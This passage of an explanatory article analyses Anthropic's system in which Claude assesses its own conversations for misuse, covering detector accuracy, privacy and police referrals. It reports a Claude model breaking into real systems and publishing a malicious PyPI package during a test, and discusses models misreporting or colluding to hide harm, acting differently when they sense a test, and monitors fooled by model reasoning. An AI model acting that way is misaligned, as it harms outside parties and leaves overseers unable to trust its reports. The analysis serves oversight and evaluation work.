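Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and its F1 score of 84.0%, which is an average of precision and recall. Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. If half of the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught only five more of them than the compression detector, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers flooded a user's history with 25 copies of the messages from one session, Magnet's recall was 66%, against 43% for the compression detector, whose 20 places had filled up with duplicates. With 15 copies, the compression detector was ahead, by 71% to 62%.

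Self-assessment most resembles the detector that judged each session alone. Claude is trained for the task and sees the user's messages, so its recall on divided attacks could be well above 44.6%, but training can't give it evidence from other sessions. Grouping helps if a few of the sessions look suspicious. If an operation has 30 sessions and Claude has a 5% chance of flagging each one, the chance of at least one flag is 79%, but the chance of three or more is only 19%, and lower still if they must fall on the same day. An attacker who spreads sessions out over time would be easier to find with a window of several weeks, which 30-day retention would allow.

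Magnet has its own weakness with long histories, because a user's total never goes down. If a part turns up in 1% of a web developer's ordinary sessions, the chance that it has appeared at least once is 18% after 20 sessions and 95% after 300. Busy, honest users would eventually look like attackers unless old sessions expired. Magnet also finds only attacks that experts have already divided into parts, whereas Claude can flag a harm that nobody has described. Using both would cover more than either alone, with Claude looking for unfamiliar harm within a conversation and a system like Magnet looking for known harm across many conversations.

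Isak and Dressman tested only attackers who used a single user ID. Anthropic groups activity by organisation, which also links several accounts at the same company, but this fails against someone who spreads the work over stolen keys or unrelated accounts. For such cases, Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or IP address, which are harder to get many of than user IDs.

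## Whether a model can be trusted to judge itself

Nearly all of Anthropic's uses of self-assessment start with Claude's verdict on a conversation it took part in. How far to trust that verdict depends on what Anthropic wants to detect. Detecting a harmful user requires Claude to report on what someone else asked for, while detecting a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) would require Claude to report on itself. Anthropic built self-assessment to find harmful users, but much of the evidence on self-judgement comes from models reporting on their own conduct.

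### A reviewer in the same context

O'Shei argues that Anthropic has given up an independent reviewer for one that understands context better. A small moderation model often misunderstands a conversation because it can't reason deeply, but it is isolated from whatever jailbreak or invented persona worked on the main model. Claude has no such isolation when it reviews itself. If a prompt has got past Claude's training, the same weights review the exchange moments later, and Anthropic has to hope that the change of task breaks the attacker's framing. O'Shei calls this a circular dependency.

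A separate model that reviews the conversation is only partly isolated from the jailbreak, since it has to read it too. 凤凰网 points out that sophisticated prompts easily get past small monitors. Claude is still at a disadvantage compared with a separate reviewer, because it has already accepted the attacker's story and acted on it.

The best evidence here is Anthropic's test with 24 tasks, in which Claude probably flagged at least 16 of the 19 attacks it had just helped to succeed. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 60% to 95%. But a story that persuades Claude to help evidently doesn't always persuade it that the request was harmless. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reported that other models also sometimes help with requests they judge to be harmful. Claude also has more information when it writes the report, including its finished response.

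The results for Fable 5 also limit how much the shared context can be reducing Claude's accuracy. Measured against a reference classifier that had taken no part in the conversations, Claude missed only 6% of the high-priority ones, whatever the cause. But that is an average over ordinary traffic, where skilled jailbreaks are presumably rare, so Claude could do much worse on them without changing the average much.

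### When context changes the verdict

Anthropic has also published strong evidence for O'Shei's side. An alignment assessment it released in September 2026 covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's machines. The prompt said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

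The researchers later showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call, one at a time and without the rest of the session. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. For an internal research model in another incident, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

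This comparison exaggerates the effect of context, because the separate instances were asked directly, while the original model gave an opinion only when the subject came up in its reasoning. In another experiment, closer to self-assessment, the researchers cut off the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model, with the session still in its context, whether its actions might affect real systems.

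| Point in the session | Answers that acknowledged a real-world effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after it decided to upload the package (about action 70) | up to 88% |
| Action 170 | about 60% |
| Action 250 | about 15% |
| Actions 870 to 1,690, during which it published the package | near 0% |
| After action 1,690 | about 40%, then 30% |

The changes at actions 870 and 1,690 followed compactions, in which a summary replaces the long history in the model's context.

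Mythos 5 became less reliable at reporting its own actions as the session went on. This favors frequent self-assessment reports, because a conversation flagged by an early report stays flagged even if later reports rate it harmless. But if Claude works for 30 hours on a single request, it may report only at the end, which removes this advantage.

In self-assessment, the instruction always comes last, which probably helps too. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the task's scope directly before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action.

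A separate reviewer doesn't necessarily do better. Anthropic tested an offline monitor for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an article on a technology company's website, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the turns, tool calls and results.

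A reviewer's independence therefore depends on what it reads as well as on whether it took part. When Claude writes its report, the reasoning behind its latest response is probably still in the KV cache, so self-assessment may share the monitor's weakness.

But the monitor was checking for a reckless model, and nobody in that session was trying to misuse Claude. Mythos 5 had misled itself, whereas a user who lies to Claude does so in their own messages, which a reviewer has to read even if Anthropic removes Claude's reasoning. The jump from 1% to 50% therefore doesn't measure how the same change would affect misuse detection.

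### Whether Claude is too lenient

A model might also understand a conversation and still judge its own part in it too leniently. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, compared models' audits of their own work with an outside judge's verdicts. They gave 12 models from seven model families three facts about each of 150 invented people and set six personal writing tasks, such as a dating profile or a description of the person's flat.

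In a separate turn, each model then marked which claims in its own response the three facts supported, and which rested on a stereotype or on nothing. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the 12, judged all 143,616 claims in the same way. On a sample of 400 claims, a person who didn't know its verdicts agreed with it 95% of the time about whether a claim was acceptable.

| Model | Unsupported claims, by its own audit | Unsupported claims, by the outside judge |
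|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Some models were far too lenient on themselves, but six of the 12 were clearly stricter than the judge. On average across the 12 models, the self-audits marked 40.1% of claims as unsupported, close to the judge's 41.6%.

The self-audits did badly at ranking the models against each other. Sun and colleagues ranked the models by each measure and calculated the rank correlation:

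ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The squared differences add up to 458, so ρ = 1 − 2,748/1,716 = −0.60. The models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Much of the effect comes from two small models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, ρ is −0.33.

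Self-audits were more useful for comparing responses from the same model. If one response had more unsupported claims than that model's median and another had fewer, the chance that the model's own audit gave the worse response the worse score was between 58% and 83%, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. Nine of the 12 models exceeded 75%.

Anthropic mostly needs this second kind of judgement, because it uses Claude's reports to decide which of a model's conversations to review first. The negative correlation matters when comparing models. If Fable 5.2 flagged fewer conversations than Fable 5, Anthropic couldn't conclude that people misuse Fable 5.2 less, since it might be more lenient. Anthropic's experiment with four model sizes avoids this problem by holding every model to the same false-positive rate.

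Misuse detection also differs from the study in ways that mostly favour Claude. The 12 models had to find their own mistakes, apparently without training for the task. Claude mainly judges the user's request, and Anthropic trains it by comparing its verdicts with a teacher's, so leniency lowers its score. However, the invented people in Sun and colleagues' study weren't trying to deceive anyone.

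Leniency seems most likely in the field that records whether Claude refused. It could also affect the main verdict, since fulfilling a harmful request was Claude's mistake too. The incident assessment contains a hint of this, as Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic sees Claude's self-assessments, although users don't. A direct test would compare Claude's recall on harmful requests it refused with its recall on equally serious ones it fulfilled.

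### Deliberate misreporting

A colluding model would go further than leniency and report a conversation it knows was harmful as harmless, either to protect the user or to hide its own actions. Anthropic's researchers must already have known about this problem. The projects that Zhang and colleagues credit include a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on monitors that reuse the cache of an "untrusted" model. A model is untrusted if its developers can't rule out that it is working against them.

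In self-assessment, the responder and the assessor have the same weights and the same context. Whatever led Claude to act as it did is still there when it writes the report, so it could cover for itself without the coordination that two different models would need.

Claude is fairly unlikely to collude with the harmful users it is asked to detect. It would need some reason to protect them, and another model or a person can check the evidence in the transcript. If Claude misreported on a large scale, Anthropic would see its recall fall when comparing its reports with a separate classifier's verdicts.

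Misreporting on a small scale would be much harder to notice. Suppose Claude deliberately left out one in 100 of the harmful conversations it would otherwise have flagged. Its recall would drop from 78% to 77.2%. In a sample of 1,000 harmful conversations, the standard error of the recall is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

so the drop would disappear in the noise.

Self-assessment is much weaker for detecting a misaligned model. Such a model might not even have to lie, since it could truthfully report that nobody had asked for the harm it did. Claude has sometimes flagged its own overreach, but those cases would not include any overreach that a model chose to hide.

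A model's account of itself has already misled Anthropic once. In July 2026 the company described the cyber incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly called the real internet a simulation in its reasoning. In September the company withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said.

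Mythos 5's activations are weak evidence that its statements and its internal state differed. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences, and in 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, its descriptions suggested that the environment was real. The descriptions sometimes include made-up details, however, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight.

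Testing for deliberate misreporting is hard because the model may recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge using interpretability readings concluded that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little idea of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

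Until someone measures that, a model's honesty in an audit is limited evidence of its honesty elsewhere. This is mainly a problem when detecting misaligned models. Anthropic can measure how accurately the model detects harmful users on real traffic, where there is no test for it to recognise.

### What the teacher gets wrong

Even if Claude reports honestly and no attacker has influenced it, it can be wrong because its teacher, Claude Mythos Preview, was wrong.

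Errors in the training examples do more damage than gaps. Claude can fill a gap from what it already knows, as it apparently did with fraud, but an error trains it to go against that knowledge. If the teacher always treated a certain kind of surveillance software as an ordinary business tool, Claude would lose points in training every time it correctly flagged a request for it, and learning the task better would make it repeat the teacher's mistake more consistently.

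Anthropic generally answers doubts about self-assessment by describing it as one layer among several. But the later reviewers, a prompted classifier and then people, start from the conversations Claude flags, so they can correct its false alarms but not its misses. To catch those misses, Anthropic needs detectors that examine the conversations separately and make different mistakes from Claude's.

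If Claude misses a share *a* of harmful conversations and another detector misses a share *b*, then

share that both miss = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. Suppose Claude misses 22% and the other detector misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 6.6% of harmful conversations get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 16% do. If the second detector misses everything that Claude misses, the figure is 22%, and it has added nothing.

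Some of Anthropic's detectors do make different mistakes, since self-assessment has found organisations that the other safeguards missed. In the cyber incidents, Fable 5's usual classifiers were switched off, but Anthropic found that they would have blocked the three main incidents, including the one that the offline monitor missed. noze adds that the classifiers would have fired within the first 7,000 tokens. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks dangerous autonomous actions, was less consistent. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's.

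However, Claude, its teacher and probably the prompted classifier are all Anthropic models and may well share blind spots. noze recommends using a fresh instance of the same model, without the accumulated context, as a cheap check on AI agents. That would remove the session's influence but not the shared blind spots.

O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with deterministic controls, which are fixed limits that apply regardless of any model's judgement. One example is a rule about which machines an agent may reach, though such a rule can't detect a romance scam. He also points out that a company relying entirely on its provider's self-assessment can't independently verify it.

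People could look for shared blind spots by reading a random sample of the conversations that Claude did not flag. In the earlier example, where 0.5% of conversations are harmful, Claude leaves 986,150 of every million unflagged, and 1,100 of those are harmful, so a reader would need to read about 900 to find one. Leads from victims, the police or other companies require much less reading and don't depend on how any model classifies harm.

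## Privacy, mistaken flags and accountability

Staff would have to read about 900 private conversations to find one violation that Claude had missed. Reviewing flags takes far less reading, but many of the people Claude flags have done nothing wrong either, and they don't know they've been reported.

### Who is covered

Self-assessment is on by default. According to 新智元, a company can avoid it only by signing a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't keep the company's conversations. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the individual plans (Free, Pro, Max and Ultra) from zero retention, even for Claude Code.

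For companies, the exemption is limited because Anthropic doesn't normally offer zero retention on its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required 30 days of retention for every Fable and Mythos model since Fable 5. A company with a zero-retention agreement could get Fable 5 by turning on retention for one workspace, a separate area of its account, but self-assessment would presumably then apply there. In September, Anthropic promised eligible customers temporary zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. For other companies, the exemption matters mainly on newer Claude models outside the Fable and Mythos families.

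The technique doesn't require an exemption, because Claude could write its report from the cache and Anthropic could delete the conversation a moment later. But a reviewer would have no conversation to check the flag against, and the report's one-sentence explanation would still reveal something about what the customer had written.

Anthropic still monitors customers who are exempt from self-assessment. Under zero retention, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce the Usage Policy. It can also store conversations when necessary to comply with the law or combat misuse.

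### What Anthropic's terms tell users

According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an outside summary of the rules, a Safeguards Team monitors the use of Claude and may review what people type. Anthropic can throttle, suspend or permanently close the account of someone who breaks the rules. Users therefore had notice of monitoring in general before the news in October that Claude does part of it.

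A flag can also change what Anthropic may do with a conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), which covers the consumer plans, lists safety review as a ground for using chats, separate from the user's consent. If a conversation is flagged for review, Anthropic may use all of it to improve detection, including to train models for the Safeguards team. If Claude flags a harmless chat by mistake, Anthropic could therefore use it even if the user has refused to let Anthropic train on their chats. Applying this policy to self-assessment flags is an inference, because the page dates from March, three months before Fable 5, and refers to safety review in general.

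The written rules on who may read a conversation have loosened. When the 30-day rule began in June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set out the terms for companies that previously had zero retention. The current version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, differs in two places.

| | June 2026 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag for "potential harm" |
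| What Anthropic may keep after 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or data the law requires it to keep | Data that an automated system has flagged, or data the law requires it to keep |

Under the June wording, Anthropic could keep data longer than 30 days only if it was part of an investigation, whereas now an automated flag is enough. Anthropic calls these exceptions rare. If self-assessment flags count, and Claude wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the exception would cover about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. A customer who relies on the text has less protection than before, though Anthropic may only have described its existing practice more exactly.

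Both versions limit access to a small group of approved reviewers and record every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Eligible organisations can also get logs showing when someone has read their data.

Anthropic's general terms for commercial customers allow it to keep conversations for up to two years if they violated the Usage Policy, and the related safety scores for up to seven. A score may therefore remain for up to five years after the conversation is deleted. Someone who wanted to show that the score was wrong would not have the conversation as evidence.

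Users can dispute a ban because they know about it. If a mistaken flag never leads to a ban, the user doesn't know there is anything to dispute, so the flag is corrected only if Anthropic's own reviewers notice the mistake.

### The reaction in October

新智元 reports that protests filled the replies to Anthropic's announcement on X. One commenter, Doctor Vey, wrote that nobody needs such a system and that users should decide for themselves what is moral. Another, Frank Brown, objected to the number of innocent people a 1% error rate would affect. These two comments, chosen by a sensational article, don't measure public opinion, but they raise different problems.

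Doctor Vey's objection is weak for ransomware or fraud, which harm people who had no say in the user's decision. It is stronger when a request affects only the user, or when the limit is simply a company's choice. Claude applies such limits too, and users cannot see exactly where it has learned to set them.

Brown's point holds for individuals as well as for the total. If Claude's everyday false-positive rate is the same as in Anthropic's test, someone who has three harmless conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, would get 11 false flags a year on average. Most regular users would then have been flagged at some point without knowing it, but the flags wouldn't be evenly spread. A person who mostly asks for recipes might never get one, while a nurse who asks about fatal doses, a novelist writing about a poisoning or a security researcher might get dozens.

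Most of these people would notice nothing. A low-priority flag may never reach a reviewer, and a prompted classifier rereads flagged conversations and can clear some of the mistaken flags. The usual harm is the loss of privacy if a stranger reads a conversation about someone's health or their employer's plans. A wrongful ban is much rarer but much worse, particularly for a developer whose business runs on Claude.

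Zhang and colleagues published their post two weeks before these comments, but it partly answers them. They call the report a "preliminary" assessment. A flag is meant to be used to choose what a person reviews next, and the decision about the user comes later. This addresses the fear of automatic punishment but not the complaint about privacy, since the review itself exposes the conversation.

Anthropic runs the system silently because attackers who see a block can reword their request. That justifies hiding the verdict on a conversation, but not the existence of the system, which ran for about four months before Anthropic described it. It also doesn't rule out telling people later, such as by notifying users whose flags a reviewer had dismissed, though an attacker might then open accounts just to learn which requests get flagged and which explanations satisfy a reviewer.

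Anthropic could publish totals with much less risk: how many conversations Claude flags in a month, how many of those a person reads, how many turn out to be violations, and how many bans Anthropic reverses. These numbers wouldn't help an attacker word requests to avoid being flagged, and together they would show how many innocent people the system affects. The published 1% figure can't show that because it describes only the first step.

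### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Large companies objected to retention because many of them work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or financial information that isn't yet public. They told Anthropic that if a person had to review a flag, it should be one of their own staff.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026 after working on it with more than 100 customers, including a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system is in public beta. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes it as a way for zero-retention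 customers to find misuse spread across many requests.

Claude's inputs and outputs go into customer-controlled storage in Amazon's or Google's cloud. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys, set the access rules and keep the audit log. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy once the data is there.

Automated systems then look for patterns across requests in a rolling window of this traffic. The signals Anthropic lists include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The systems can also detect AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, such as one that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database.

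When the systems find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect it from the company's storage or feed it into the team's usual monitoring software. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations itself. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

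The customer's keys don't keep the conversations secret from the monitoring systems, which have to read the text to analyse it. The customer is trusting that only those systems will read it. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves the provider's environment.

Some features don't work under this arrangement. For example, Anthropic's service for processing large batches of requests doesn't accept new batches. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

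Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's article mentions self-assessment, so it is unclear whether the system uses it. Starting a search across many requests with Claude's short reports would take little compute. However, 新智元 wrote in October that zero-retention customers are exempt. That was before the public beta, and the exemption may not extend to customers who have the new safeguards.

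Sending flags to the customer has advantages. A bank's security team knows whether it authorised a test attack, while Anthropic would have to guess from the conversation. If criminals have stolen the bank's API key, the warning goes straight to the victim, who can cancel the key. It also partly addresses O'Shei's complaint that compliance teams have no independent way to check the provider's assessments. A customer that holds the full record can verify each Safety Case and run its own detector over the same conversations to look for misuse that went unflagged.

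The safeguards are weak when the customer is itself the offender. The API customer with more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse would have received the warnings about its own conduct. Anthropic restricts the safeguards to eligible organisations, so their effectiveness depends heavily on how well it chooses them. Anthropic also can't train its classifiers on the false alarms that a customer's staff identify, so it loses a source of corrections.

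The new safeguards may not give an employee any more privacy. Under the ordinary terms, a mistaken flag might lead a stranger at Anthropic to read the conversation. Under the new safeguards, the reader works for the employee's own employer and may have more reason to care what the employee wrote.

### When Anthropic calls the police

The consequences are most serious when Anthropic refers a conversation to the police. Brinsa, drawing on news reports, describes two such referrals in 2026, within about six weeks of each other.

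On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson said this was the safeguards process "working as intended". The man told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. As of 4 September, the police had not arrested him and prosecutors had not charged him.

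In the second case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, threatened in a chat with Claude to carry out a shooting at the county sheriff's office. The following night she added that she owned a new gun. According to her arrest report, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them because they were so severe, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

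No published account ties either referral to self-assessment, and there is reason to suspect that another system was involved in Florida. Claude's report covers harmful requests, and a person who announces a plan hasn't necessarily requested anything. The nightly list of accounts with several high-priority flags in a day would also be a slow way to catch a single threat of violence. But in the Florida case, as in self-assessment, an automated flag was followed by human review, so the case shows that such a flag can lead to a referral.

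It also shows that a reader can learn little from the text alone, because a joke, a diary entry and a real plan can use the same words. Ignoring such words is also risky, as Brinsa acknowledges. Days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed.

Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, by what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall short of it. In San Francisco, more than three days passed between the threat and the call, and an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic took that long to find the messages, to read them or to decide what to do. Brinsa doesn't argue that Anthropic should have stayed silent in either case.

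Brinsa also cites *AI Accomplices?*, a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno on how chatbot developers approach violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published it on 23 November 2026. Aaronson and Moreno searched the websites of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta for an account of the steps that lead from a conversation to a decision. This method suits the question of accountability because users can hold a company only to rules they can read, but it can't show whether Anthropic has careful rules that it doesn't publish.

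The case for keeping flags hidden is much weaker for these rules. Someone who knows that Anthropic calls the police over a specific threat, with a named target and a claim to have a weapon, mainly learns not to make such threats to Claude. The drawback is that a few people with real plans might keep quiet. But people who joke about violence or use Claude as a diary would know what could happen, and anyone Anthropic reported could check whether it had followed its own rules.
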